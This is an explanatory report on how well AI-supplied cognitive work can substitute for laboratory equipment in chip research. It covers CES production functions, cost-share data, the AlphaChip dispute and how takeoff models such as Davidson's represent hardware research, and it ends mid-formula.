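# Substitution between capital and cognitive work in hardware research, and what it does to forecasts of AI-driven growth

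## What is the elasticity of substitution, and why does it matter for AI in hardware research?

The elasticity of substitution measures how well one input can replace another. Research on computer chips needs both cognitive work and machines. Engineers design circuits, analyse measurements and plan experiments, while machines print, etch and inspect the silicon on which the engineers test their ideas. AI systems can take over cognitive work. If they come to do it cheaply and in bulk, the effect on chips will depend on how well extra thinking can make up for a lack of extra machines.

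If a chip company gained a million competent AI engineers overnight but no new laboratories, its chips might improve hardly any faster, because the newcomers would queue for the same test wafers as everyone else. Or the chips might improve much faster, because better simulations and better-chosen experiments would get more out of each wafer. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) describes the same disagreement about AI software research, where the scarce input is computing power for experiments. Optimists expect researchers to get by with fewer experiments by designing them more carefully, while sceptics reply that somebody must eventually test the ideas at scale. Both positions are coherent, and they correspond to different values of the elasticity of substitution.

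Hardware research is research and development that raises the computing performance a dollar buys, from chip design to manufacturing processes. Building more factories to make existing chips does not count. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, from the research organisation Forethought, makes the same distinction between chip technology (better chips) and chip production (more chips), and treats each as a separate feedback loop through which AI could speed up its own progress. Forethought puts the odds that the chip technology loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 65%, so it matters a good deal how hardware research responds to AI.

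A cognitive task is a piece of work that a person or an AI system could in principle do remotely or by thinking alone. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) measured automation by the share of these tasks that AI could do. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of them, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate them all. Equipment is the physical capital used in research, such as lithography tools (the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon), pilot production lines, test wafers and measuring instruments. AI labour is the cognitive work that AI systems do. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the quantity of AI labour is the computing power available for running AI systems, multiplied by the efficiency of the software and divided by the computing power that one AI worker needs.

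That makes the word "capital" ambiguous here. Chips and lithography tools are both capital goods, but the chips that run AI workers supply cognitive work, while a lithography tool is something that cognitive work may or may not replace. Researchers also define capital differently. In Whitfill and Wu's formulas, it is computing power for research and includes no laboratory equipment. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and economic growth, separates compute capital from other capital. So does *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the mathematical summary of Davidson's model, which lists capital, labour and effective compute (computing power adjusted for the quality of the software) as separate inputs. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, instead counts AI as one of his "machines", along with microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators. Anyone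 applying an elasticity "between capital and labour" from one of these works to another therefore needs to check what the capital was. For hardware research, the useful split is between equipment alone, K, and all cognitive work, human or AI, C.

### A formula for combining two inputs

Economists usually describe the combination with a CES production function, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

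F = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

F is the research input, the effective amount of research that the company gets from its equipment K and its cognitive work C. The weight a, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much equipment counts relative to cognitive work. The exponent ρ (rho), called the substitution parameter, can take any value up to 1 and sets how well one input can replace the other. Doubling both inputs doubles F for any value of ρ.

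The formula has the form of a generalised mean, a type of average, as Jones notes of a similar index in his own model. The exponent determines which mean it is: arithmetic at 1, geometric at 0, harmonic at −1, and the smaller of the two numbers at minus infinity. The lower the exponent, the closer the average is to the scarcer input.

An exponent has no obvious economic meaning, so economists translate it into the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma): the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. The translation takes a few lines. One more unit of cognitive work raises F by (1 − a)C^(ρ−1)F^(1−ρ), and one more unit of equipment raises it by aK^(ρ−1)F^(1−ρ). A company that wants its research at the lowest cost buys both inputs until the last dollar spent on either brings the same gain. At that point the ratio of the two gains equals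 the ratio of the two prices, p_C for cognitive work and p_K for equipment:

((1 − a)/a) × (K/C)^(1−ρ) = p_C/p_K

Solving for the input ratio and taking logarithms gives

ln(K/C) = (1/(1 − ρ)) × [ln(p_C/p_K) + ln(a/(1 − a))]

If cognitive work becomes 1% more expensive relative to equipment, the company raises its ratio of equipment to cognitive work by 1/(1 − ρ) per cent, so σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Researchers can therefore estimate σ by measuring how this ratio changes with relative prices. Whitfill and Wu use an equation of the same form, with computing power in place of equipment, and estimate σ from how the ratio of computing power to staff at AI companies changed with relative prices.

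To see what the different values mean, suppose the company starts with one unit of each input and equal weights (a = 0.5), so that F = 1. It then doubles its cognitive work and keeps its equipment the same.

| σ | ρ | Name of the case | Research input after the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | Fixed proportions (Leontief) | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | −1 | Gross complements | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0 | Cobb-Douglas | 1.41 |
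| 2 | 0.5 | Gross substitutes | 1.46 |
| infinite | 1 | Perfect substitutes | 1.50 |

With fixed proportions, the extra engineers have nothing to do. When the elasticity is below 1, the inputs are gross complements, meaning the extra engineers help but the scarce input limits output. At exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, F = K^a × C^(1−a), in which enough of one input can always make up for a shortage of the other. Above 1, the inputs are gross substitutes, and the company could in principle do research with one of them alone.

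In the last column, one doubling of cognitive work raises research input by 33% at σ = 0.5 and 46% at σ = 2, a difference too small by itself to support a theory of runaway progress. The gap widens with further doublings: the second and third add 20% and 11% at σ = 0.5, but 54% and 63% at σ = 2. After ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, research input is 2.0 times its starting level at σ = 0.5 (close to its ceiling with fixed equipment), 32 times at σ = 1 and 272 times at σ = 2.

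The cause is a change in how much a further increase in each input adds. At the start of the example, 1% more cognitive work adds 0.5% to the research input, whatever the elasticity. After cognitive work has doubled once, another 1% adds only 0.33% at σ = 0.5, still 0.5% at σ = 1, and 0.59% at σ = 2. Jones derives a similar result for research in general. In his model, a small improvement in the productivity of machines speeds up progress in proportion to the machines' share of research spending. Because he assumes that research tasks are complements, the effect weakens as the machines improve. For modest changes, then, the cost share is nearly enough to estimate the effect, and σ adds only a small correction. AI labour is unusual because it could grow by orders of magnitude while the number of lithography tools barely changes, and the effect of such a large increase depends mainly on σ.

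Public arguments about AI-driven growth often confuse σ with ρ, which can reverse a conclusion. Complements have a σ between 0 and 1 and a negative ρ, so a value of 0.6 describes complements if it is σ and quite strong substitutes if it is ρ. *Endogenous Sigma-Augmenting Technological Change* (Kemnitz and Knoblach, 2020) cites a σ of 0.45 to 0.87 for capital and labour in the United States economy, which is equivalent to a ρ of −1.22 to −0.15. A reader who mistook these σ values for ρ would calculate elasticities between 1.8 and 7.7 and conclude that plentiful labour hardly needs capital.

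### Why two elasticities need a common starting point

Cantore and Levine (2011) show in *Getting Normalization Right* that, except in the Cobb-Douglas case, the value of the weight a depends on the units used to measure the inputs, so a can't be treated as a share. They compare it with the constant in Newton's law of gravitation, which takes one value in metres and kilograms and another in feet and pounds. The elasticity, unlike a, has no units.

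Suppose a company has 10 laboratories and 1,000 engineers, with a = 0.5 and σ = 0.5. If we put 10 and 1,000 into the formula, doubling the engineers raises the research input by 0.5%. If we instead count the same engineers as 10 teams of 100, doubling them raises it by 33%. The choice of unit also distorts comparisons between elasticities. When engineers are counted individually, the gain from doubling them rises from 0.5% at σ = 0.5 to 89% at σ = 2, whereas in the table above it rises from 33% to 46%. Most of the apparent effect of the elasticity therefore comes from counting engineers individually.

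The remedy goes by the name of normalisation, which Klump, McAdam and Willman (2011) define as fixing baseline values for the relevant variables. One picks a starting point, with equipment K₀, cognitive work C₀ and research input F₀, and writes everything relative to it:

F/F₀ = (s(K/K₀)^ρ + (1 − s)(C/C₀)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Now s is the actual share of research spending that goes to equipment at the baseline. All functions in this family give the same amount of research at the baseline, and the same value for one more unit of either input, whatever their σ. They differ only when the company moves away from the baseline. Kemnitz and Knoblach draw this as a set of curves, each showing the combinations of inputs that give the same output. The curves touch at the baseline, and σ determines how sharply they bend away from it.

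Normalisation also shows how much the result depends on the cost share, s. At σ = 0.5, doubling the cognitive work raises the research input by 11% if equipment accounts for four fifths of spending, and by 67% if it accounts for one fifth. That difference is far larger than the one between σ = 0.5 and σ = 2 at equal shares, so an argument about hardware research needs to give the cost share as well as the elasticity.

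Economists disagree about how much normalisation achieves. *Normalization in Production Functions* (2019) finds the normalised form more general and easier to handle than the alternatives. Temple (2012), in *The calibration of CES production functions*, accepts it as a simple way to set the parameters when the data exist, but objects to the further claim that it isolates the effect of changing σ. The choice of baseline year is a reason for caution with chips, because curves that agree at one year's mix of engineers and tools will disagree at another's. Normalising removes the arbitrary effects of units, but the effect of a higher elasticity still depends on the year chosen.

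### Two substitutions, one inside the other

So far, C has represented all cognitive work as a single quantity. But a chip project needs many different cognitive tasks, and for some time AI may be able to do only some of them. This introduces a second elasticity, which people often confuse with the first.

The equipment elasticity is the elasticity of substitution between equipment and all cognitive work. It measures how well more thinking, whether by people or AI, can make up for fewer test wafers. The task elasticity is the elasticity of substitution between different cognitive tasks. It measures how well more of one kind of thinking can make up for a shortage of another, and so how well plentiful AI labour on the tasks that AI performs can compensate for scarce human labour on the rest. Substitution within a single task is simpler, at least in the models. In Jones's model, for example,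 either a machine or a person does the task, and the research team uses the machine if it delivers more per dollar.

One can write the second substitution as another CES function inside the first. Let AI perform a fraction f of the tasks (the automation share), and let x be the amount of work that AI puts into each of those, relative to the starting point, while people put the same work as before into each of the others. Then

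C/C₀ = (f × x^τ + (1 − f))^(1/τ)

and the task elasticity is 1/(1 − τ), just as σ was 1/(1 − ρ). Take a task elasticity of 0.5 and a hundredfold increase in AI labour on every automated task, with equipment fixed and accounting for half of research spending at the baseline. The research input then comes out as follows.

| Automation share | Total cognitive work | Research input, equipment elasticity 0.5 | Research input, equipment elasticity 2 |
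|---|---|---|---|
| Half of tasks | 1.98 | 1.33 | 1.45 |
| All tasks | 100 | 1.98 | 30.25 |

When AI does half the tasks, the half still done by humans limits total cognitive work to just under double, and the equipment elasticity makes little difference because there is little extra cognitive work to substitute for equipment. When AI does every task, the task elasticity no longer matters, since every task has grown a hundredfold. Research then doubles or grows thirtyfold, depending on the equipment elasticity. The numbers are illustrative, but the pattern is general for complementary tasks. Substitution between tasks matters most while automation is partial, and substitution between cognitive work and equipment becomes important as automation nears completion.

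An answer to one question therefore does not settle the other. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) still find explosive growth when they account for bottlenecks, provided that the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Fast automation can get around scarce human labour, but it does not produce more lithography tools, so a pessimist about equipment could accept the point about tasks and remain just as pessimistic.

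Some economists expect the two elasticities to lie on different sides of 1. In *Hardware and software*, Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024) propose a theory of growth in which physical action and information are complements, while the components within each group are "mutually substitutable". In their theory, people and AI are good substitutes in supplying the thinking, but no amount of thinking can replace the physical inputs. The parallel with the two elasticities is loose, because the theory counts computing power as a physical input, along with machines and manual labour, and because it treats AI and human work as closer substitutes than most models of AI-driven growth do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that calibrated models set the task elasticity between 0.5 and 0.67, using estimates for capital and labour in the whole economy. Those estimates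 measure a third kind of substitution, distinct from substitution between tasks and from substitution between thinking and laboratory equipment.

### From research input to better chips

The CES function turns equipment and cognitive work into research input. It does not yet say how fast chips improve. For that, growth economists use an idea production function, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a form that it describes as common in the macroeconomics of innovation. With A for the level of the technology (here, the computing performance a dollar buys) and F for the research input, it reads

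dA/dt = A^(1−β) × F^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of the technology, F^λ/A^β. More research raises this rate, and λ determines how strongly. Whitfill and Wu take λ to be at most 1, because researchers working in parallel may duplicate some of each other's work or get in each other's way. If β is positive, the growth rate falls as A rises, unless research increases. Ideas get harder to find, so each further percentage gain takes more research than the last.

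Suppose the research input grows at a steady rate g_F. The technology can grow steadily only if the numerator F^λ and the denominator A^β grow equally fast, which requires λ × g_F = β × g_A, so g_A/g_F = λ/β. This ratio, called the returns to research (r), is the technology's long-run growth rate divided by the growth rate of its research input. At r = 2, each doubling of the research input eventually brings two doublings of performance per dollar.

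The formula splits the question about the million engineers into two parts. Suppose they double the total cognitive work of a very large company, the equipment elasticity is 0.5, the shares are equal, λ = 1 and r = 2. The research input rises by a third, and chips at first improve a third faster. Growth then drifts back towards its old rate because the company works through the easier ideas sooner, but chips end up permanently better, at about 1.78 times (1.33 squared) what they would have been at the same date. With an equipment elasticity of 2, they would be 2.12 times as good, but a one-time increase in AI labour would still not raise the growth rate permanently.

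Progress can accelerate if improving the technology also increases the research input. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* works through this case for software. If AI systems do the research, and every improvement lets the same computers run proportionally more of them, then F rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes a constant times A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates when λ exceeds β, that is, when r is above 1. The acceleration can be gradual. With a gap of 0.39 between λ and β, software quality has to double about 8.5 times before its growth rate rises tenfold.

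Hardware research has the same kind of feedback loop, because better chips run more AI workers per dollar, but the loop increases only cognitive labour, not equipment. If AI performed all the cognitive tasks, a 1% gain in chip performance per dollar would let a company run 1% more AI labour for the same money. With equal shares for labour and equipment, and no new equipment, that would add 0.5% to the research input in the first round. Later rounds would add less and less if the equipment elasticity is below 1, the same 0.5% if it equals 1, and more each time if it is above 1.

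## What work do people, AI systems and physical equipment do in developing a chip?

Several kinds of company usually share the work on a new generation of chips. Designers such as NVIDIA decide what the circuits should do and how to arrange them. Manufacturers such as TSMC develop the process, which is the long series of steps that builds circuits on silicon, and toolmakers such as ASML develop the machines that carry out those steps. Some companies both design and manufacture chips. Design is mostly thinking and computation. Process and tool development also takes a lot of thinking, but engineers have to test repeatedly on real silicon.

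### From architecture to package

Design begins with the architecture, which sets how many processing units the chip has, how much memory sits beside them and how data moves between them. Architects test their choices in software, so a trial requires little besides computing time. Based on this architecture, logic designers then write code in a hardware description language such as Verilog that specifies what each part of the circuit does in each clock cycle.

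Verification engineers check that this code does what the architects intended. They simulate the chip running programs, prove some properties mathematically, and load the design onto emulators, cabinets of reconfigurable chips that imitate the new chip much faster than ordinary simulation does. Verification often takes more effort than writing the logic, because a bug is so expensive once the chip has been manufactured. In physical layout, software translates the code into millions or billions of small standard circuits, and engineers position them, connect them with wires, and check the timing and power use.

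All the work up to this point comes before fabrication. The emulators and server farms it uses supply computation, as do the chips that run AI workers, so this part of research gets cheaper as chips improve.

Then the designers send the finished layout to the manufacturer. Mask makers write the pattern of each layer onto a mask, a plate that the lithography tool uses to project the pattern onto the silicon. A leading-edge chip needs dozens of masks. The factory builds the chip layer by layer over about three months. If the first chips contain a serious bug, the designers may have to pay for new masks and wait again.

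The manufacturer starts developing the manufacturing process years earlier. Process engineers choose materials, gases, temperatures and exposure doses, and try them on test wafers. Sometimes they need only a short loop, in which the wafer goes through just the steps under study. A full run takes about as long as making a product, because the steps have to happen in order. Measurement specialists then check line widths and film thicknesses and look for defects. Yield engineers, who work to raise the share of chips that function, trace failures to the steps that caused them. Packaging engineers mount the chip, connect it to memory and power, and test whether the assembly survives heat and bending.

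Companies publish few figures for individual stages, so the times and costs below are only orders of magnitude for a leading-edge chip.

| Stage | Cognitive work | Equipment | One cycle | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Choosing and modelling options | Computers only | Hours to days per simulation | Salaries and computing |
| Logic design | Writing and revising code | Computers only | Minutes to hours per change | Salaries and computing |
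| Verification | Writing tests, proofs, debugging | Emulators | Hours to days per round of tests | Millions of dollars for large emulators |
| Physical layout | Arranging blocks, fixing timing | Computers only | Hours to days per run | Salaries, software licences, computing |
| Mask making | Correcting the patterns | Mask writers, inspection tools | Weeks per set | $10 million or more per set |
| Process development | Choosing recipes, analysing results | Fabrication tools, test wafers | Days to weeks for a short loop, about three months for a full run | Thousands of dollars per wafer, over $100 million for the most advanced lithography tools |
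| Measurement | Interpreting images and signals | Microscopes, optical tools | Minutes to days per sample | Millions of dollars per tool |
| Yield improvement | Tracing failures to their causes | Production line, testers | Weeks to months | Lost wafers and time on the line |
| Packaging | Modelling heat and stress | Bonding and test equipment | Weeks, including reliability tests | Test packages and time on the equipment |

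Buying more equipment only partly solves the problem of long cycles. If every full run takes three months, a process team can do about four in a row per year. A second pilot line would let the team test more recipes at once, but each run would still take three months. Extra thinking can improve the choice of what to test in each run, but it can't supply the result before the run ends, so waiting time limits progress separately from equipment.

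*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper on how AI could speed up technological change, includes a simple model of such waiting in research generally. In the model, researchers first do the tasks that can run in parallel, so each addition to the workforce helps less, and the pace of progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then speeds up progress about thirteenfold. This version of the model leaves out the tendency of ideas to get harder to find, which would reduce the gain further.

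### How the money divides

For research in general, MacAskill and Moorhouse take a labour share of about 70% from US National Science Foundation figures. They use it as the exponent on cognitive work in a Cobb-Douglas formula, C^0.7 × P^0.3, where P combines physical labour and physical capital. The exponent matters a lot to their result. With an allowance for researchers duplicating one another's work, making progress ten times faster immediately would take about 21.5 times as much cognitive work if thinking were the only input, and about 80 times as much if P were held fixed.

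The 70% figure is well supported. The foundation's statistical centre, NCSES, surveys American companies every year, and its *Research and Development* notes that labour makes up most of their research costs. Salaries, stock-based pay and temporary staff together made up 69% of spending in 2021 and 68% in 2022. In 2023 the share was 70%, calculated from the amounts in NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates*.

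Semiconductor research is somewhat less labour-intensive. Moris and Rhodes (2024), in *U.S. Business R&D in Semiconductor-Related Industries*, put labour at 66% of research costs in semiconductor manufacturing in 2021, and at 58% among the makers of semiconductor machinery. NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for by the company and others* breaks the 2022 costs down further, which gives these shares:

| Share of research costs, 2022 | All US industries | Semiconductor manufacturing | Semiconductor machinery |
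|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 68% | 64% | 57% |
| Depreciation, leases and equipment expensed at once | 6% | 7% | 9% |
| Materials and supplies | 7% | 10% | 12% |
| Everything else | 19% | 20% | 22% |

(Rounding explains why one column adds up to 101%.)

Non-labour costs make up 36% of chip manufacturers' costs, but those that clearly pay for equipment are only 7% of the total, or 16% with materials and supplies, which presumably include test wafers. The rest of the non-labour share is royalties, purchased services and a large unspecified remainder.

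On the other hand, 7% is almost certainly too low. The survey counts depreciation, the yearly loss in value of equipment a company already owns, and a growing industry buys more than it wears out. In NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for and performed by the company*, capital spending on semiconductor research in 2022 was $4.98 billion, against $2.67 billion of depreciation. Using capital spending instead of depreciation raises this item from about 6% to 10% of company-funded research costs, though capital spending includes buildings and software as well as machines. Depreciation also leaves out the return investors expect on the money tied up in a laboratory. A good deal of learning about yield happens on production lines, whose machines may never appear in a research budget. Moris and Rhodes found that research accounted for only about $5 billion of the $32 billion semiconductor companies invested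 in the United States in 2021.

The labour share is also an imperfect measure of cognitive work. It includes the pay of many technicians and some engineers who work with their hands. Going by the rounded headcounts in Moris and Rhodes, technicians made up roughly a tenth of research staff in semiconductor manufacturing in 2021, but around two fifths in semiconductor machinery. The labour share also leaves out some cognitive work, because some of the spending on purchased services and software licences pays for other people's thinking. When they decline to lower their 70%, MacAskill and Moorhouse make the related point that AI could take over some of the work that companies now book as non-labour costs.

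The figures also don't separate design from process development. The survey classifies each company by its main line of business, so the manufacturing total can mix circuit designers with process engineers, while some design software companies fall outside both industries. It also covers only research done in the United States, and TSMC and ASML do most of theirs elsewhere. The labour share is probably above 64% at a pure design company and below 64% in a process development team.

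Forethought assumes that human cognitive labour makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research, which lowers its estimate of the returns to research from about 5 to about 3. The 60% figure looks reasonable as an industry average but too high for toolmakers, where all labour, including technicians, makes up only 57%. Davidson's model of AI takeoff gives equipment a 30% share, which is consistent with the official figures only if equipment is defined broadly.

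### Why a cost share is not an elasticity

A cost share describes one moment and is a good guide only to the effect of small changes. The elasticity of substitution describes how that share changes as the mix of inputs changes, so it can't be estimated from one year's accounts.

Suppose three chip companies each spend 66% of their research budgets on cognitive work and 34% on equipment, but have equipment elasticities of 0.5, 1 and 2. Cognitive work then becomes ten times as plentiful at each company while the amount of equipment stays the same, and prices adjust until each input's price again equals the value of one more unit of it. Cognitive work's share of research costs falls to 16% at the company with an elasticity of 0.5, stays at 66% at the company with an elasticity of 1, and rises to 86% at the company with an elasticity of 2.

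By using a cost share as an exponent, MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore assume an elasticity of 1. They say openly that they chose a Cobb-Douglas formula, and they accept in their main text that extra AI labour becomes "less and less useful" when capital lags behind. But the 70% share doesn't support that choice of formula. The near-constant share from 2021 to 2023 doesn't either, because it would be evidence of an elasticity near 1 only if the relative price of the two inputs had changed a lot and nothing else had shifted the balance between them.

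### Layout and the dispute over AlphaChip

AI can save engineers' time in chip development, which makes cognitive work cheaper. It can also reduce the number of test wafers needed, in which case cognitive work replaces equipment. Most of the best-known results up to late 2026 are about engineers' time.

AlphaChip, a Google system, is the most famous and most disputed of them. It places macros, the large ready-made blocks (often memories) whose positions affect a chip's speed, power use and size. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The program places the macros on a grid one at a time. Other software then positions the smaller circuits and computes a "proxy cost" from wire length, layout density and wiring congestion. A lower proxy cost gives the program a higher reward.

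In *Nature* in 2021, the Google team reported that its system, AlphaChip, needed less than six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those of human engineers on every important measure. Google has since said that it used AlphaChip layouts in several generations of its own AI chips. But in 2022 another Google study claimed that simulated annealing, when properly implemented, did better than AlphaChip. Simulated annealing is a decades-old method that moves the blocks at random, keeps changes that improve the layout and accepts some that worsen it to avoid getting stuck.

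*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) reports the longest series of independent tests done outside Google. The AlphaChip team objected that the group's original experiments had skipped pre-training (practice on other chips beforehand), used too little computing power, perhaps stopped the training too early, and tested on outdated manufacturing technologies. It also complained that the work had not been peer reviewed.

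In a revision from late 2025, Cheng and colleagues dealt with the technical objections. They trained the model both from scratch and from the pre-trained version that Google had released in August 2024. They ran 256 data-collection jobs in parallel instead of 26 (Google had used 512), trained for 400 iterations instead of 200, and gave the larger designs up to two more attempts if training failed to converge. They also added test designs in 7-nanometre technology. They judged the results by power, performance and area as well as proxy cost, taking those measurements after a commercial design tool had finished the wiring.

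Simulated annealing and human experts still beat the latest AlphaChip while using substantially less computing. This is partly because AlphaChip's critics had also improved their annealing program, which reached proxy costs up to 26% lower than the earlier version did in the same time, with a quarter of the resources.

This is strong evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning beats older methods in general. It is weaker evidence about how much the system helps Google internally, because Google had not fully released the original data and code as of November 2025, and Cheng and colleagues left out a newer option that combines AlphaChip with another placement program in order to test the original claims. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) also finds AlphaChip inefficient because it needs too many trial placements to learn, and proposes learning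 the reward from human experts' layouts instead. This proposal suggests that the original system did not reliably outperform those experts.

Who is right hardly matters for substitution, though. If Google is right, AlphaChip replaced engineers' time, and if the critics are right, an algorithm that needs less computing could have replaced the same time years ago. Neither algorithm would save test wafers, because engineers never used wafers to decide where to put the macros.

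### Circuits, code and verification

Results on smaller circuits are less controversial. In *PrefixRL* (2021), Roy and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a reinforcement learning system to design adders and similar arithmetic circuits. NVIDIA reported that the best adder took up 25% less area than one from a commercial tool at the same speed, and that its Hopper chips contain almost 13,000 circuits designed this way. The main benefit was better circuits, and any time saved was incidental. Commercial tools such as Synopsys's DSO.ai search through the many layout software settings that engineers used to adjust by hand. Synopsys counted 100 commercial designs made with DSO.ai by early 2023, which is good evidence of adoption but doesn't show how much faster the projects went.

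Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a system in which language models propose and test changes to code, found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for a forthcoming Google chip. Google's engineers checked and accepted their removal. The developers acknowledged that the standard design software would have caught the same redundancy later, so the practical gain was small.

Writing hardware code from scratch has been harder. In June 2025 Pinckney and colleagues at NVIDIA published *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems*, a test of 783 tasks written by experienced hardware engineers. The best models solved at most 34% of the code generation tasks at the first attempt, and tasks that involved verification were especially difficult. Models have since become much better at coding in general, so the figure is better read as a starting point than as a limit. *ChipNeMo* (2023) describes language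 models that NVIDIA adapted to help with other cognitive tasks in its own chip projects. They answered engineers' questions, wrote scripts for design tools and summarised bug reports.

Some start-ups aim to automate much more of chip design. Two leaders of the AlphaChip work, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025 to do this, and it raised about $300 million in January 2026. Cognichip, which announced itself in 2025, is building AI models for the same purpose. The funding shows that investors expect large savings in design, but it isn't evidence that the savings exist, and it has little to do with process development.

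Verification is the one part of the design side where more thinking could save a lot of physical work. If AI finds a bug before the masks are made, the company avoids needing a new mask set and waiting months for new wafers. So even a task that uses no equipment can reduce the need for it elsewhere. Measuring this effect would require counting the repeat rounds of manufacturing that AI prevented, which can't be determined from benchmark scores or hours saved on bug reports.

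### Process recipes and lithography

Simulation and better-chosen experiments could reduce the number of wafers needed in process development. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if experiments became the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to designing and analysing them well. They also expect simulations to replace many physical experiments in some fields. They don't discuss chip manufacturing, and the closest field they list is materials science.

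In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, Kanarik and colleagues (2023) at the toolmaker Lam Research built a virtual plasma etching process in which players choose the machine's settings, see the result and pay for each experiment. Human engineers played against Bayesian optimisation, a family of algorithms that use the results so far to pick the next experiment. The engineers did better at the start, when the settings were far from the target, while the algorithms were much cheaper at the fine adjustments near the end. Handing over from an expert to an algorithm partway halved the cost of reaching the target compared with the expert alone.

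That is direct evidence of thinking replacing trials, since the players paid for experiments and not for their own time. The wafers were virtual, however, so the study doesn't show how much of the saving would carry over to a real factory. It also covers only one step of a process that has hundreds, many of which affect one another.

Chip companies already simulate much of their process research. Their software calculates how heat, gases and implanted atoms will change the silicon, and how the resulting transistor will behave, so engineers can rule out bad options before making wafers. These calculations depend on measurements from earlier wafers. Simulation can save many trials with a familiar material, but engineers have to test a new material in the laboratory before they can trust a simulation of it. Better simulators might raise the equipment elasticity over time, but a single successful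 simulation doesn't establish that.

In lithography, a more mature example, calculation has routinely replaced trial masks and wafers since long before the current wave of AI. The smallest features on a chip are finer than the wavelength of light that most lithography tools use, so a mask with the intended pattern would print a distorted one. Engineers compute in advance how the light will behave and alter the shapes on the mask to compensate. Without these calculations, they would have to repeatedly print wafers, measure the errors and make new masks.

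Recent progress has mainly made the calculations faster. NVIDIA's cuLitho software runs them on graphics chips, and the company reported a speed-up of more than 40 times when it announced the software in 2023. A year later, it said that TSMC was putting cuLitho into production and that generative AI had doubled the speed again. Faster calculation lets engineers correct masks more thoroughly. Any further saving in wafers depends on how accurately the calculations model the light and the chemistry, which engineers still have to check by printing and measuring test patterns.

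## How do growth models represent substitution in hardware research?

Growth models reduce the engineers, test wafers and laboratories behind a new chip to a few quantities and a formula that combines them. Some models omit equipment. Others include it and either hold it fixed or let it grow with the rest of the economy. These choices can affect a model's predictions as much as the elasticity of substitution does, and they are easy to overlook because they seem like routine details.

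### The Full Takeoff Model

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) treats hardware research as a separate sector. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the core of the model is three CES functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, human labour and effective compute, which represents AI labour. Output in each time step determines how much capital and effective compute the economy has in the next, and how many tasks AI can do. The human workforce and the economy's general productivity grow at rates set outside the model.

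Davidson assigns a fixed fraction of the tasks in each sector to capital: about 50% in goods production, 30% in hardware research and none in software research. In the model, AI can take over tasks from people but not from capital. If a simulation made a test wafer unnecessary, the model would still assign 30% of hardware research tasks to capital, and it could represent the saving only through the elasticity of substitution between equipment and cognitive work.

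In *Takeoff speeds report*, the long document behind the model, Davidson explains the mechanism with a simplified version in which every elasticity equals 1. He starts from a world in which people do all the cognitive tasks. With K for equipment and L for human labour, the research input is

F = K^0.3 × L^0.7

He ends with a world in which AI does all of them. With M for AI labour, the formula becomes

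F = K^0.3 × M^0.7

In between, AI does a fraction f of the cognitive tasks and people do the rest, so that, apart from a constant,

F = K^0.3 × L^(0.7(1−f)) × M^(0.7f)

Automation shifts weight from people to AI but leaves the weight on equipment at 0.3. Doubling AI labour raises the research input by 27% when AI does half the cognitive tasks, and by 62% when it does all of them. A 100% increase would require doubling equipment as well.

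Davidson uses this formula to estimate when AI becomes the main source of growth in hardware research. He guesses that the human input will grow by about 17% a year once people recognize AI's economic potential, and that effective compute will grow by roughly 100% a year. AI then adds 0.7 × f × 100% to the growth of the research input, which passes 17% when f is about a quarter. But this comparison overstates the human contribution, which the formula also scales down, to 0.7 × (1 − f) × 17%. With that corrected, AI overtakes people at an automation share of about 15%. Bottlenecks between tasks raise this threshold, and Davidson's guess for software research, with both corrections, is around 35%.

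The 30% share for equipment comes from figures on research in general. Davidson took them to mean that labour's share is 65%, or perhaps as high as 90%, depending on how one classifies certain costs. He also left manual work out of the model, and suggests counting manual tasks as capital tasks. By that definition, 30% is probably too low for toolmakers, because they have high non-labour costs and employ many technicians.

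### How AI takes over tasks in the model

AI takes over a cognitive task once a developer has trained a system that can do it and there is enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace the people who do it now. An increase in effective compute helps meet both conditions, because it allows larger training runs and more AI workers. In hardware research, the lack of a capable system is nearly always what holds automation back, because the sector employs few people and replacing them takes relatively little computing power.

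Davidson also gives AI researchers a one-time advantage by multiplying the output of a system that can do every research task by about 60: a factor of 10 for thinking faster, 3 for working without sleep or leisure, and 2 for better motivation. This raises M but doesn't make wafers come out of the factory sooner, and the CES function has no term for waiting. The model's delays come later, when factories have to manufacture the improved chips. Users can add a further lag between the design of a chip and the start of its production.

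In the full version of the model, two CES functions sit one inside the other. The inner function joins human and AI work across cognitive tasks. It has the same form as the nested formula introduced earlier, except that people who lose their tasks to AI move to the tasks that remain. Davidson spreads them evenly. If the total number of researchers stays the same, each remaining task gets 1/(1 − f) times as many people, and cognitive work becomes

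C/C₀ = (f × x^τ + (1 − f)^(1−τ))^(1/τ)

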